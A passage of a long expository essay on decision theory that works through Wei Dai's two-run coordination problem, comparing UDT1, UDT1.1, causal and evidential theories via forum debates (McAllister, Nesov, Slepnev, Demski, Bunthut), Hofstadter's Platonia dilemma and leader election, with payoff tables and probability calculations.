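A defender of the act version might call Dai's two-run problem unfair, but it already meets the condition that Yudkowsky and Soares suggest for making a similar game fairer. In that game, someone keeps a copy of a functional agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The functional agent always loses, while followers of other theories might win. Yudkowsky and Soares call this unfair and suggest that it would be fairer to compare her with a causal agent who has to act differently from a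 causal copy. In Dai's problem, each agent faces a copy of itself, and the copies get different numbers, so they have a way to differ.

Barnett keeps the choice of policies but removes the impossible suppositions. In this policy-based causal theory, the agent's graph contains only physical facts, and she intervenes on a node for her policy, which causes her acts and also affects what predictors and simulations of her do. If one such node causes the acts of both copies, AB and BA are again worth $10 each. The objection that copy 1 can choose only her own act applies here as it did to UDT1.1. Barnett answers that a policy is just a collection of pairs, each matching a problem with an act, so choosing an act amounts to choosing among the sets of policies that contain it. But in the two-run problem, A on input 1 belongs to both AA, which is worth $0, and AB, which is worth $10. Choosing that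 act doesn't determine which of the two policies the runs follow, so the policy node has to do more than collect acts that the copies choose separately.

The table shows what each run gets under each theory with different added assumptions. Where AB and BA tie as policies, the table gives the result if both runs settle on the same one.

| Theory | Added assumption | Each run gets |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Run 1 expects B from the other and run 2 expects A, perhaps because they remember a plan | $10 |
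| Causal | Each run expects B from the other | $0 |
| Causal | Each run is undecided and flips its own fair coin | $5 on average |
| Evidential | A match is equally likely after either act, and both runs break the tie alphabetically | $0 |
| Evidential | Both runs trust the record of 100 pairs | $10 |
| Functional or timeless, choosing acts | One node stands for the output on every input | $0 |
| Functional or timeless, choosing acts | Each input has its own node, with no link between them | The same as a causal theorist with the same expectations |
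| Functional, choosing policies | The agent sets a node for the whole function | $10 |
| Policy-based causal | One policy node lies behind both copies | $10 |

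## Can the right beliefs about the other run solve it? McAllister's construction

UDT1 rates both acts equally in Dai's problem because it assigns the same probability to a match after either one. In the forum discussion, Vladimir Nesov objected that Dai had no right to assume this. Dai had inferred "S(1) = B implies S(2) = A" from "S(1) = A implies S(2) = B". But S(1) has only one value, so one of the two suppositions about it is false, and a false supposition implies anything. The probabilities an agent assigns under the two suppositions therefore needn't be symmetric. Dai replied that something in the algorithm would then have to treat the two cases differently, and he could see nothing in UDT1 that did.

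McAllister sided with Nesov and gave an example. The definition of UDT1 does not specify a mathematical intuition, so he specified one under which the two runs give different outputs.

| Run | Act it considers | History it expects | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | F (run 1 outputs A, run 2 outputs B) | 20 |
| 1 | B | H (both output B) | 0 |
| 2 | A | E (both output A) | 0 |
| 2 | B | F (run 1 outputs A, run 2 outputs B) | 20 |

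Run 1 compares 20 with 0 and outputs A. Run 2 compares 0 with 20 and outputs B. History F follows, as both expected, and the runs collect $20 between them. There is no tie to break and neither run considers a policy, so McAllister concluded that an agent can win here without UDT1.1. (In one version of his comment, run 2 expects H after A. That must be a slip, since run 2 outputs B in H. Another version has E, and both histories are worth nothing, so the choice is the same.)

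He did require the mathematical intuition's probabilities for the four histories to add up to 1 for each input and output. He also required it to meet some minimal standards, such as giving no probability to a history that conflicts with the act under consideration.

McAllister also thought these particular beliefs made sense. If someone interferes with run 1 to make it output B and changes nothing else, run 2 still outputs B and the result is H, as run 1 predicted.

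That defence also shows that the beliefs have little to do with logical correlation. Run 2 outputs B in both F and H, so run 1 expects B from it whatever run 1 does. Likewise, run 2 expects A from run 1 in both cases. Each run reasons like a causal theorist who is correctly certain of the other's output. Dai had asked whether logical correlation alone could lead the runs to different outputs, but McAllister's agent does not use that correlation.

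### The charge of cheating

Nesov called the example cheating, although it supported his own claim. He said McAllister had picked the strategies he wanted and then assumed they were built into the agent's mathematical intuition from the start. Anyone with that much freedom over an agent's beliefs can make it choose any available act, so the same method would "prove" that some UDT1 agent makes the worst possible choice in any given problem.

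McAllister answered that he was offering only an existence proof. He argued that somebody could build a UDT1 agent with these beliefs, and that it would act correctly if it faced Dai's problem. He did not claim to explain where the mathematical intuition comes from, and neither had Dai.

McAllister's example shows that an agent fitting the definition of UDT1 can solve the problem. Dai had shown that UDT1 fails with symmetrical beliefs and an ordinary way of breaking ties, but not that every agent fitting the definition must fail. However, many sets of beliefs satisfy McAllister's constraints, and the agent fails with some of them. The table below compares his beliefs with their mirror image, which produces BA, and with two sets that leave the agent with nothing.

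| Beliefs | Run 1 expects after A / after B | Run 2 expects after A / after B | Outputs of runs 1 and 2 | Each run gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAllister's | F / H | E / F | A, B | $10 |
| Mirror image | E / G | G / H | B, A | $10 |
| Half of each | F / H | G / H | A, A | $0 |
| Always matched | E / H | E / H | A, A if both break the tie alphabetically | $0 |

The third set combines run 1's beliefs from the first row with run 2's beliefs from the second. Each run expects the other to output B and outputs A itself. Each wrongly expects to be part of a history worth 20. Either run's beliefs would have worked with the other run's beliefs from the same row, so the beliefs have to be coordinated just as the outputs do.

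The fourth set is the perfect correlation that Dai tried first. Under it, the runs face a tie and may both output A, in which case they get nothing, as they expected. Requiring beliefs to match what actually happens excludes the third set but not the fourth.

### Accuracy about what did not happen

McAllister tried to answer Nesov's objection with three conditions meant to exclude the losing beliefs without referring to which outputs win. First, the mathematical intuition must assign probability 1 to a single history for each act. Second, the act a run chooses must yield its expected utility. Third, the mathematical intuition must also be accurate about the acts the runs didn't choose, so changing the algorithm's output on one input while leaving its other outputs alone must produce the history that the mathematical intuition predicted for that change.

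Two inputs, two outputs and four histories give sixteen probabilities to fill in. Eight are zero because the history conflicts with the output. He then worked through the cases for the other eight and found that every complete set of beliefs either leads to a win or breaks one of his conditions.

A shorter argument gives the same result. If both runs output A, the second condition requires run 1 to have expected E from A, worth 0. The third requires it to have expected G from B, worth 20, because run 2's output stays at A when run 1's changes. But then run 1 would have chosen B. The same reasoning excludes two outputs of B, leaving AB and BA. The always-matched beliefs fail the third condition because run 1 expects H after B, when the actual result would have been G.

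Under the third condition, each run in effect chooses the best reply to what the other run actually does. The only remaining pairs of outputs are therefore the two Nash equilibria without randomness. That is enough for Dai's problem, where both equilibria pay each run $10. But if AB paid each run only $1 and BA still paid $10, the conditions would not be enough, because the beliefs in McAllister's first table would still satisfy all three. McAllister expected that other problems would require something far subtler in place of the third condition, and he wouldn't have been surprised by a game in which the third condition excluded every winning UDT1 agent.

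Even in the simple case, two sets of beliefs remain, and Nesov asked which of them the agent would actually have. He also rejected the demand for certainty, because an algorithm that is certain of the outcome must somehow have inferred it, and he couldn't see how it could do that from the statement of the problem. McAllister replied that the agent's builder could choose between the two sets by a further rule, such as alphabetical order. Nesov objected that the builder only picks a general algorithm for estimating what follows from what, not its answer in a particular case.

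McAllister and Nesov nearly agreed on what a full solution would look like. McAllister suggested that it would be a formal decision theory that requires the builder to choose a UDT1 agent that performs correctly, and Nesov said that this more or less worked. But a builder who compares agents by how they perform in Dai's problem has to look at both outputs of each agent, so she would be comparing policies even if the agent she builds never does.

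### Where suitable beliefs could come from

Nesov suggested that the symmetry might be broken because the number 1 is different from the number 2, and the agent's probabilities depend on what it manages to prove with limited resources, so implementation details matter. He wrote that the mathematical intuition should be uncertain about the other copy, but it might still make the probabilities slightly unequal, and perhaps that would be enough to break the symmetry.

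A small bias in a run's beliefs is enough to decide its output. Suppose run 1 puts the chance of a match at 49% after A and 51% after B. Then A is worth 10.2 and B is worth 9.8, so it outputs A. For both runs to win, run 2 needs the opposite bias. If it has the same 49% and 51%, it also outputs A and neither run gets anything. Limited resources might well produce biases, but nothing in Nesov's suggestion makes them opposite on the two inputs. If their directions were effectively random and independent, the runs would win half the time, no better than if they flipped separate coins.

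A convention would do better, because it would give McAllister's beliefs a source. If the algorithm knows that everyone who plays Omega's game follows the rule "1 takes A, 2 takes B", the runs will have those beliefs. The convention also determines which of the two winning sets the agent will have, which was Nesov's question. But somebody has to supply a convention for each problem, just as they would a tie-breaking rule written in by hand.

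Repeated play doesn't guarantee that the runs will establish a convention. Suppose they see both outputs after every round, and each expects the other to repeat its last output. Once a round ends in AB, run 1 expects B and sticks with A, while run 2 expects A and sticks with B, so they win every round from then on. But if the first round ends in AA, both switch to B, then both switch back to A, and they never win. This kind of learning preserves a difference between the runs but can't create one. It also relies on a record of earlier rounds, which the runs in Dai's problem don't have.

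Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that Bayesian players of an endlessly repeated game come to play almost as in a Nash equilibrium if they can see one another's past moves and their beliefs contain a "grain of truth". A player's beliefs contain a grain of truth if the player's prior gives some weight to the way the others really behave. The two runs that keep switching together don't meet this condition, because each expects the other to repeat itself and gives no weight to the possibility that the other will switch. We can't fix this just by adding the missing hypothesis to both priors, because the learners would then behave differently, and their new behaviour might be missing from the priors too.

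### Predicting the other run from oneself

An agent might instead use its beliefs about itself to predict what a similar agent will do. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a mathematical theory of such agents. Instead of hypotheses about its environment, as an ordinary Bayesian agent has, this agent has hypotheses about whole "universes", each of which describes the behavior of both the agent and everything else. It therefore predicts its own acts along with its observations, and treats each act as evidence about which universe it is in.

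The update is Bayes' rule. If w(λ) is the agent's current weight on universe λ, and λ(a) is the probability of the agent's act a in that universe, then supposing a changes the weight to

w(λ | a) = w(λ) × λ(a) / ρ(a),

where ρ(a) is the average probability of a over all the universes, weighted by w. The agent predicts the other player from these new weights. When players move at the same time, no universe contains a causal link between their acts. The connection comes entirely from the agent's uncertainty about which universe is real. This is a form of evidential decision theory, and Meulemans and colleagues adopt it openly. They leave functional decision theory aside, partly because it is hard to formalise in their setting.

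They illustrate the theory with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 2, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets nothing. Each agent gives prior probability α to the hypothesis that the other is an identical copy. With probability 1 − α, the other's policy is an independent draw from the same pool of policies. In a single round, the expected payoff of cooperating is 2α − 1 higher than that of defecting, whatever the pool contains, so the agent cooperates if α is above 1/2. The game has many rounds, but the agents care only about the current one. If the agents start out defecting, they see that their actions always match, which makes the copy hypothesis more probable. Once its probability passes 1/2, they cooperate from then on. If α is too low, they may defect for ever.

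Meulemans and colleagues use Occam's razor to justify a high α. A universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so a prior that favours simple universes favours copies. The belief in similarity then has a basis that doesn't depend on which act wins, which Nesov found missing from McAllister's table.

Their worked examples, however, are prisoner's dilemmas, in which resemblance helps. Suppose agents with the same prior play a repeated game where each gets $10 only if their outputs differ, leaving out the numbers 1 and 2 for now. Suppose also that α is 0.6 and that 70% of the pool outputs A in the first round. If an agent outputs A, the other's output differs only if the other is an independent draw that outputs B, which has probability 0.4 × 0.3. The expected payoff is therefore $1.20 for A and, by the same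 calculation, $2.80 for B. Both agents output B and get nothing. After seeing that their outputs matched, they raise the probability of the copy hypothesis from 60% to about 83%. Meulemans and colleagues point out that identical deterministic agents in a symmetric game act alike in every round. In this game, that means they lose every round. As they learn more about their resemblance, their beliefs move closer to the always-matched beliefs.

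The paper's general theorem doesn't exclude this result. Given a grain of truth and a prior that doesn't rule out any history, the agents come close to what Meulemans and colleagues call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is optimal given its own beliefs and those beliefs agree with what actually happens. In the two-run problem, AB is such an equilibrium, but so is AA if the runs hold the always-matched beliefs.

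Another of their results resembles Nesov's complaint about cheating, that suitable beliefs can make an agent do anything. In a more general setting, where agents may also be uncertain about their rewards, they prove that *any* set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some choice of beliefs. By this theorem, such beliefs can also agree with everything the agent ever observes, because the agent never tries the acts it is wrong about.

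Once the numbers are restored, a copy with the same policy may give a different output, so what a run infers about the other depends on how its prior divides the weight among AA, BB, AB and BA. Suppose each run is certain that the other is a copy. Run 1 then values A at $10 times AB's share of the combined weight of AA and AB, and works out its other values in the same way. An evidential theorist makes the same calculation from a record of earlier pairs, using frequencies instead of prior weights.

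| Prior weight on AA, BB, AB, BA | Run 1's values for A and B | Run 2's values for A and B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, 40%, 10%, 10% | $2.00, $2.00 | $2.00, $2.00 | Both runs tie |
| 40%, 40%, 15%, 5% | $2.73, $1.11 | $1.11, $2.73 | A and B, $10 each |
| 50%, 30%, 12%, 8% | $1.94, $2.11 | $1.38, $2.86 | B and B, nothing |

With the second prior, the runs win even though each considers a match much more likely than not. With the third, AB is again more probable than BA, but run 1 sees A as riskier because of the extra weight on AA, and the runs fail.

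Occam's razor doesn't obviously favour the winning prior. A policy that ignores its input is presumably simpler than one that uses it, so AA and BB should get most of the weight. Whether AB is simpler than BA, or AA simpler than BB, depends on the language used to describe policies. Whether the runs get $10 each or nothing would therefore depend on a lucky choice of language.

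## Variants without a tie: what choosing a policy adds

In Dai's problem, AB and BA have the same payoff, and UDT1 fails because it breaks a tie badly. The tie may be the only problem, in which case a small bonus for AB would let an agent that chooses acts succeed. Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who had worked with Nesov on formal versions of updateless decision theory, debated this on LessWrong in February 2018 with Abram Demski, another writer on the subject.

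Slepnev had proposed a method for games in which all the players want the same outcome. He said it solved Dai's problem, given some way of breaking ties. Demski replied that assuming a tie-breaker was basically UDT1.1 already. Slepnev disagreed. He pointed out that every decision theory, even ordinary expected utility theory, needs a rule for ties, so such a rule can't be what UDT1.1 contributes. During the exchange, he described three games in which the best outcome is unique.

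### A bonus for one division

In the game closest to Dai's, both runs prefer AB to BA. Slepnev gave no figures, so suppose AB is worth 20 in total, BA 10, and a match 0. UDT1.1 scores each policy by its total, which makes AB the only best policy. Both runs therefore select it, even if they would have broken a tie by flipping separate coins.

An agent that chooses acts may also do well. Under Dai's symmetrical beliefs, a match has the same probability p whichever act a run chooses. Run 1 values A at 20(1 − p) and B at 10(1 − p), while run 2 values B at 20(1 − p) and A at 10(1 − p). Unless the runs are certain of a match, run 1 outputs A, run 2 outputs B, and they collect the 20. They would do the same if AB paid only a cent more than BA. So for an agent with these beliefs, the original failure came only from a tie. The bonus pairs A with 1 and B with 2, so swapping the letters now changes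 the payments.

With other beliefs, the runs can produce BA even though AB is worth more. Suppose each run treats the other's output as independent of its own, and run 1 gives probability q to run 2 outputting B. Then A is worth 20q to run 1 and B is worth 10(1 − q), so it outputs A only if q is above 1/3. By the same calculation, run 2 outputs B only if it gives more than 1/3 to run 1 outputting A. If each run gives equal probability to the other outputting A or B, they produce AB. But if each gives 80% probability to the other producing its output in BA, run 1 values A at 4 and B at 8, run 2 values B at 4 and A at 8, and they produce BA. Each run's expectation is then correct, and neither could do better by changing its output alone, since the outputs would then match.

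Demski connected this with a theorem by Jessica Taylor. Her paper *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* is about agents that respond only to their current observation, as the two runs do. (CDT is causal decision theory. SIA is a rule for self-locating probabilities, which isn't needed here because a run that reads its number knows which run it is.) She proved that if a policy has the highest possible expected utility, no act it prescribes can be improved on while the rest of the policy stays fixed. If some observation had a better act, shifting a little probability towards it would raise the policy's expected utility, so the policy could not have been optimal. The converse is false, because a cooperative game can have Nash equilibria that are not optimal.

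BA is one of these. Even if both runs moved gradually towards AB together, they would lose money at first. Let each run play its part in AB with probability t and its part in BA otherwise, using independent randomness. On average they collect

20t² + 10(1 − t)².

This is 10 when t is 0, falls to about 6.67 when t is 1/3, and exceeds 10 only when t is above 2/3. An agent that improves its policy by small steps could therefore stay at BA indefinitely. UDT1.1 avoids this because it compares 20 with 10 directly.

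### Matching buttons

Slepnev's next game was meant to show that choosing between equilibria is a separate problem from the one UDT1.1 fixes. Alice and Bob sit in separate rooms, each with two numbered buttons. If both press button 1, each wins $100. If both press button 2, each wins $200. If they press different buttons, they win nothing. The game has two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, yet Slepnev said that UDT1 can solve it. Alice and Bob run the same program on the same input, so both press whichever button the program picks. It picks button 2 because each player then wins $200 instead of $100.

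Demski agreed that UDT1 could plausibly solve the problem, but only by assuming that the players' choices are correlated. He wanted a mechanism that would systematically produce this belief, and suspected that only UDT1.1 could offer very good guarantees. If Alice instead treats Bob's choice as independent of hers, she presses button 2 only if she thinks the probability that he will press it is above 1/3. Below that she presses button 1, and if Bob reasons the same way, they get only $100.

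The threshold is the same as in the game with a bonus for AB because the two games have the same payoffs, apart from labels and the size of the prizes. In both, each player has a good choice and a poor one. Two good choices pay twice as much as two poor ones, and a mixture pays nothing. A causal theorist would treat the games alike, but they differ for Slepnev's UDT1 because the good choices are the same act on the same input here and different acts on different inputs in the other game.

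Dai's 2009 account gives Slepnev some support, because if Alice knows that Bob is another call of the same program on the same input, she needs no further assumption about correlation. But if the input includes the player's name, or the color of a wall that is green in one room and white in the other, Alice and Bob have different inputs and Demski's worry applies in full. The policy "press button 2 whatever you see" is still worth $200.

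Even a policy cannot wholly prevent the damage that small differences in input can do. Taylor's *Buridan’s ass in coordination games*, posted in July 2018, studies a similar game. Two players get 1 each if both choose X, u each if both choose Y, and nothing if they differ, where u is between 0 and 2. Each player sees u with a small, independent error. If their readings were exact, they should choose Y whenever u is above 1, but with inexact readings that rule fails when u is close to 1. If u is exactly 1, each reading is as likely to fall above 1 as below it, so the players differ half the time and average 0.5 each instead of 1. They could agree always to choose X, but then they would get 1 each instead of 2 when u is 2.

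Taylor proved that some such loss is unavoidable if the players choose independently given their readings. For any pair of policies, there is a value of u at which the pair falls at least 0.5 short of the best possible result. This is a worst-case bound, and she notes that players with a prior over u can pick the policies that do best on average and need no randomness.

### Following instructions

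In Slepnev's remaining game, an experimenter tells Alice and Bob which button to press. The instructions may be the same or different. Each player wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing if neither does. Slepnev said that this game has one equilibrium and that UDT1 cannot reach it.

Demski didn't see the difficulty. It is better to obey, he wrote, unless you think that your obeying is negatively correlated with your copy's. Even that concedes too much. Let s be the probability that the other player obeys if this one does, and t the probability that the other obeys if this one does not. Then

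value of obeying = 500s + 100(1 − s) = 100 + 400s

value of disobeying = 100t

Obeying is worth at least $100 and disobeying at most $100, whatever the agent believes. Even with a strong negative correlation, say s = 10% and t = 90%, obeying is worth $140 and disobeying $90. The two values are equal only if s is 0 and t is 1, which means the agent is certain that the other player will do the opposite of what the agent does. An agent working with probabilities therefore obeys, except perhaps in this one extreme case, where its choice depends on the tie-breaking rule.

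The agent also doesn't need the concept of logical correlation. A causal theorist who holds the other player's choice fixed gains $400 by obeying if the other obeys and $100 if the other does not. This makes the game easier for her than the matching buttons, where her choice depends on what she expects the other player to do.

### Proofs instead of probabilities

Slepnev replied that Demski was imagining both theories with a mathematical intuition that supplies probabilities, while he preferred to imagine them with proofs. His version goes back to *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which he posted in 2011 and based on ideas that he and Nesov had developed. The agent is part of a program that represents the universe, and it can read the source code of both. It can also consult an oracle that reveals whether a formal system, such as Peano arithmetic, proves a given statement. It decides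 in three steps:

1. If the system proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent takes that action.
2. For every action, the agent looks for a utility such that the system proves "if the agent takes this action, the utility is this much". If it finds none for some action, it breaks down.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest utility found.

The opening rule, which Slepnev called playing chicken with the universe, deals with the problem that a false supposition implies anything. If the system could prove that the agent won't take an action, it could also prove that the action would lead to any utility. Under the rule, such a proof would make the agent take the action, so the system would have proved something false, which a sound system can't do. It also can't prove two different utilities for one action, because it could then prove that the agent doesn't take that action.

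In Newcomb's problem, the agent can work out from the universe program that taking one box yields $1,000,000 and taking both yields $1,000, so it takes one. Slepnev noted that the argument also applies to the symmetric prisoner's dilemma. But the agent in this model receives no input, so a question about its outputs on different inputs cannot arise.

In 2018 he described how the proof-based versions handle inputs. UDT1 receives an observation and looks for proofs of the form "if all my instances with this observation take this action, the utility is this much". Suppose the universe program tells Alice to press button 1 and Bob to press button 2. If every instance told 1 presses button 1, the utility is 500 when the instance told 2 presses button 2, and 100 when it doesn't. Until the output on the other input is fixed, UDT1 can't prove either figure, so it has no basis for choosing an action.

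It might try to prove what it does when told 2. But if the rule about playing chicken applies on every input, a sound system cannot prove that either. Some roundabout proof linking the two outputs might still exist. Slepnev claimed only that there was no easy way to prove what UDT1 needs.

UDT1.1 looks for proofs about whole policies instead. A policy fixes the output for both instructions, so the agent can work out the result from the universe program alone.

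| Policy | Alice, told 1, presses | Bob, told 2, presses | Each player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 1 | 2 | $500 |
| Always press 1 | 1 | 1 | $100 |
| Always press 2 | 2 | 2 | $100 |
| Do the opposite | 2 | 1 | $0 |

The agent finds that obeying is the best policy, looks up its own instruction and presses that button.

The same thing happens when AB pays more than BA. UDT1 cannot prove what outputting A on input 1 is worth, because the payoff is 20 or 0 depending on the output on input 2. UDT1.1 can prove that AB is worth 20. Slepnev denied that the fault lay in tie-breaking because his UDT1 never arrives at a score, so it has no equal scores to choose between.

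A reader of the 2011 post suggested relaxing the demand for proofs by treating an action without a provable utility as worth zero. Slepnev agreed that this would work as an algorithm, but he was reluctant to call its choices optimal in a universe where some actions have no provable utility. In the instruction game, this rule would give both actions a score of zero, so UDT1 would again have to break a tie.

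A better amendment would be to let the agent use proofs of upper and lower bounds. It can prove that obeying yields at least $100 and that disobeying yields at most $100, which is enough reason to obey. So UDT1 fails at following instructions partly because Slepnev's version accepts only exact figures. Bounds don't help when AB pays more than BA. On input 1, A yields either 0 or 20 and B yields either 0 or 10, so B could still be the better reply to what the other run does.

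### Reaching an equilibrium or selecting one

The table compares the theories, assuming that Alice and Bob have the same input in the button game and different instructions in the last game.

| Game | UDT1 with probabilities | UDT1 with exact proofs | UDT1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB pays more than BA | AB, BA or a match, depending on its beliefs | No provable utilities | AB |
| Matching buttons | Button 2 if it knows that the other player is the same program with the same input | Button 2 | Button 2 |
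| Following instructions | Obeys, except perhaps in the extreme tie | No provable utilities | Obeys |

The dispute over instructions comes entirely from the two versions of UDT1. Demski was right about an agent that uses probabilities, and Slepnev was right about an agent that needs exact proofs. Demski's version is closer to Dai's text, because Dai's mathematical intuition uses probabilities. An agent that fits McAllister's definition therefore always has an expected utility for each act, even when it has poor grounds for that value. Slepnev preferred proofs because they separate what we know about the theories from what we hope they would do.

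Slepnev concluded that UDT1.1 makes more equilibria reachable and is not about selecting among them. Demski thought it could be seen as selection, since in Taylor's framework the best policy is always an equilibrium. When AB is worth more than BA, each view fits one version of UDT1. The agent that uses proofs can reach neither AB nor BA, and UDT1.1 makes AB reachable. The agent that uses probabilities can end up in either, and UDT1.1 selects AB. Slepnev could fairly add that UDT1 already takes the better of two options with the buttons, so this kind of selection is not new.

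They did not settle whether an agent that chooses acts could acquire the right beliefs by some general method. Slepnev accepted that UDT1 might solve more problems with probabilities than with proofs, and said the only way to know was to formalise mathematical intuition. Dai, commenting on a later post by Demski, thought UDT1 could probably coordinate some agents with different observations, but that other cases seemed to need UDT1.1.

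A better mathematical intuition might make BA less likely, but BA remains possible even if the intuition is accurate, including about the acts the runs didn't choose. Both runs would gain if both outputs changed, but an agent has to compare policies to take that into account.

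## Copies without numbers: what randomness can and cannot replace

Comparing whole policies solves the two-run problem because the copies receive different inputs. Suppose Omega stops numbering the copies and makes the same speech to both. A policy then has only one input to cover, so the only policies left are "say A" and "say B", and the winning policies AB and BA no longer exist. UDT1 and UDT1.1 become equivalent, and copies with no source of randomness give the same answer and earn nothing.

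Bunthut, a contributor to LessWrong, presented this case as one of two penny games. In both, you and an exact copy of yourself each say heads or tails without communicating. You each get one point for saying the same thing in the matching game, or for saying different things in the differing game.

The matching game is easy. Whatever you say, your copy will say too, so you can pick heads because it comes first in the alphabet and be sure of the point. In the differing game, the same reasoning shows that any definite choice loses, so you can only choose at random. If each of you says heads with probability p, using independent randomness, you differ with probability

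p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

The chance that the copies give different answers is 18% when p is 0.1 and 42% when p is 0.3. It peaks at 50%, when both copies flip fair coins. Bunthut also imagined a less generous gamemaster, who puts the copies in identical surroundings so that their random number generators produce identical results. Those copies always give the same answer, whatever p is.

Flipping coins lowers the copies' chance of winning the matching game by as much as it raises their chance of winning the differing game. If each copy independently picks heads with probability p, they win the matching game with probability 1 − 2p(1 − p), which falls from 100% when both always pick heads to 50% when they flip fair coins.

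### Are they the same game?

Renaming one player's options is enough to turn the matching game into the differing game. If your copy's heads is now called tails, and its tails heads, every winning result that used to be a match is now a difference.

Game theorists normally assume that such renaming doesn't change a game. Each penny game has two Nash equilibria without randomness, where each player gets one point, and a third in which both flip fair coins and expect half a point each. These equilibria give no reason to think one game is harder than the other. Yet a player who reasons "my copy will do whatever I do" expects a point in one game and at most half a point in the other. Bunthut concluded that this reasoning must treat options differently depending on what they are called.

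Bunthut thought the reasoning was correct in both games. He was arguing against a hope about decision theories in which an agent treats its choice as the choice of everyone who runs its algorithm. People had expected these theories to make game theory neater, for example by guaranteeing that every game has a single solution and that rational players never miss a result they would all prefer. These hopes fail in the differing game, even though its players are identical. Bunthut considered the problem unfixable in principle, because on any account of rationality you and your copy will beat the matching game but not the differing game.

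One reader replied that whether two games are "the same" depends on what we want the comparison to preserve. Bunthut answered that the games would of course differ if the comparison had to preserve everything relevant, but that this explained nothing. One could use the same argument to defend the claim that the right choice in the prisoner's dilemma depends on sunspots.

A more helpful reply accepted the reasoning in both games but concluded instead that we need to be careful about our assumptions. Two players will find it hard to give different answers if, as far as they can tell, they and their surroundings are physically the same. Game theorists usually leave such facts out when they describe a game.

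This reply also deals with the sunspots. Suppose that Omega secretly rewires the differing game to record the opposite of whatever your copy says. You both say heads, Omega records one of each, and you both win. What matters is therefore which pairs of recorded answers one program can produce when it runs in both places, not the words themselves, and a payoff table doesn't contain that information. Renaming one copy's options changes the possible pairs, so the copies face a different problem although the payoff table is equivalent, whereas sunspots don't change the possible pairs.

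The same reader pointed out that visible numbers would remove the difficulty, as they do in Dai's problem. Bunthut replied that he had deliberately left numbers out, because the players can be certain of acting alike only without them. If twins in the prisoner's dilemma can see their numbers, they needn't act alike either.

That is a problem for an agent that chooses acts, but an agent that chooses a policy before reading its number can avoid it. With the payoffs used earlier for the twins, "cooperate whatever the number" earns $10. "Defect if you are 1, cooperate if you are 2" earns $15 or nothing, which averages $7.50 if the two numbers are equally likely. So the agent still cooperates with its twin, and it can still choose AB in the two-run problem.

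### Twenty thinkers and one telegram

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, introduced the idea of *superrational* players, who take into account that the others are reasoning exactly as they are. His main example was a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays $3, mutual defection pays $1, and a lone defector gets $5 while the other player gets nothing. He checked whether it would help to randomize. If both players cooperate with probability p, each can expect

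1 + 3p − p²,

which keeps rising until p reaches 1. Superrational players therefore cooperate for certain.

One of Hofstadter's illustrations comes closer to the differing game. You and Jane have almost identical taste in music, and two concerts take place at the same time. You are determined to hear concert A, but you would love Jane's report on concert B because she hears music much as you do. Her similar taste, however, will also lead her to concert A. The more alike you are, the more useful her report would be to you, but the less likely she is to hear concert B. He used the story to show why hoping to defect against a cooperating twin is pointless.

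Hofstadter also invented a problem, the Platonia dilemma, in which superrational players do need to randomize. An oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers and offers a billion dollars to anyone who replies by telegram within 48 hours, but nobody gets anything if two or more reply. The thinkers may not contact one another, and the winner may not share the money. Without randomizing, they all reach the same decision, so either twenty telegrams arrive or none does, and nobody gets the money.

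Hofstadter's solution was for each player to roll a die and send a telegram with probability p. Exactly one telegram then arrives with probability

20p(1 − p)¹⁹.

The slope of this function is 20(1 − p)¹⁸(1 − 20p), which is zero at p = 1/20, so a twenty-sided die is ideal. The chance of a winner is then about 38%. Otherwise, either nobody sends a telegram (36%) or several people do (26%). With N players, the best probability of sending is 1/N. Two players should therefore flip fair coins, which succeeds half the time, as in the differing game. As N grows, the chance of a winner falls towards 1/e, or about 37%.

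Each of the twenty players has just under a 2% chance of winning the billion. If the trillionaire had numbered the letters, the players could all have followed the rule "number 1 replies". Somebody would then have been certain to win, and each player would have had a 5% chance before opening the letter.

Many people objected to Hofstadter's solution, asking why a player whose die comes up badly shouldn't send a telegram anyway, since a player can't win without one. The objection has some merit, because if the other nineteen obey their dice, a player who ignores a bad roll has a 38% chance of winning instead of none. Rolling the die is therefore not a Nash equilibrium. Hofstadter answered that someone who ignores a bad roll never really decided to abide by the die. For players with weak wills, he imagined a button that rolls a die and then irrevocably sends the telegram or doesn't.

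His answer works if the players are as alike as he assumed, because if one of them would send a telegram after a bad roll, they all would, and twenty telegrams would arrive. A causal decision theorist would reject this reasoning, just as she would take the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem even if she had planned to leave it. In the two-run problem, even copies without numbers have nothing to gain by ignoring their coins, because flipping separate fair coins is still a Nash equilibrium.

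People are also less alike than Hofstadter's ideal thinkers. When he invited twenty friends to play the prisoner's dilemma against one another, fourteen defected and six cooperated. Two runs of one program come much closer to meeting his assumption that the players reason alike.

### What messages can add

Computer scientists study a similar problem called leader election, in which several computers in a network run the same program and exactly one must declare itself the leader. Unlike Hofstadter's thinkers, the computers can send messages. But Angluin showed in 1980 that they cannot elect a leader if the network is a ring and they start without distinct identities. The lecture notes *Leader election* call this result a classic.

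The proof applies to deterministic programs. Another set of lecture notes, *Leader Election*, sets it out for computers that work in step. They all start in the same state. In each round they send and receive the same messages and do the same calculation, so they end the round in the same state. If one declares itself leader, they all do so at the same time. Knowing how many computers there are doesn't help. Electing a leader is possible in some asymmetrical networks, such as a star, where the computer in the middle has more connections than the others.

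Bunthut made the same point about two copies. If you had a channel to your copy, you could predict its message by asking yourself what you would send, so you would learn nothing from receiving it.

A reader who worked on distributed computing replied that messages do help if the copies also have independent randomness. Each copy flips a coin n times, treats the results as an n-digit binary number, and sends it to the other. If the numbers differ, the copy with the smaller one answers heads and the other answers tails. If they are equal, each copy flips one more coin and answers with the result.

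The numbers are equal with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the last two coins then match half the time. The copies therefore fail with probability

1/2ⁿ × 1/2 = 1/2ⁿ⁺¹.

| Coin flips per number | Chance of failure | Average if each copy gets $10 for differing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | $5.00 |
| 1 | 25% | $7.50 |
| 3 | 6.25% | $9.38 |
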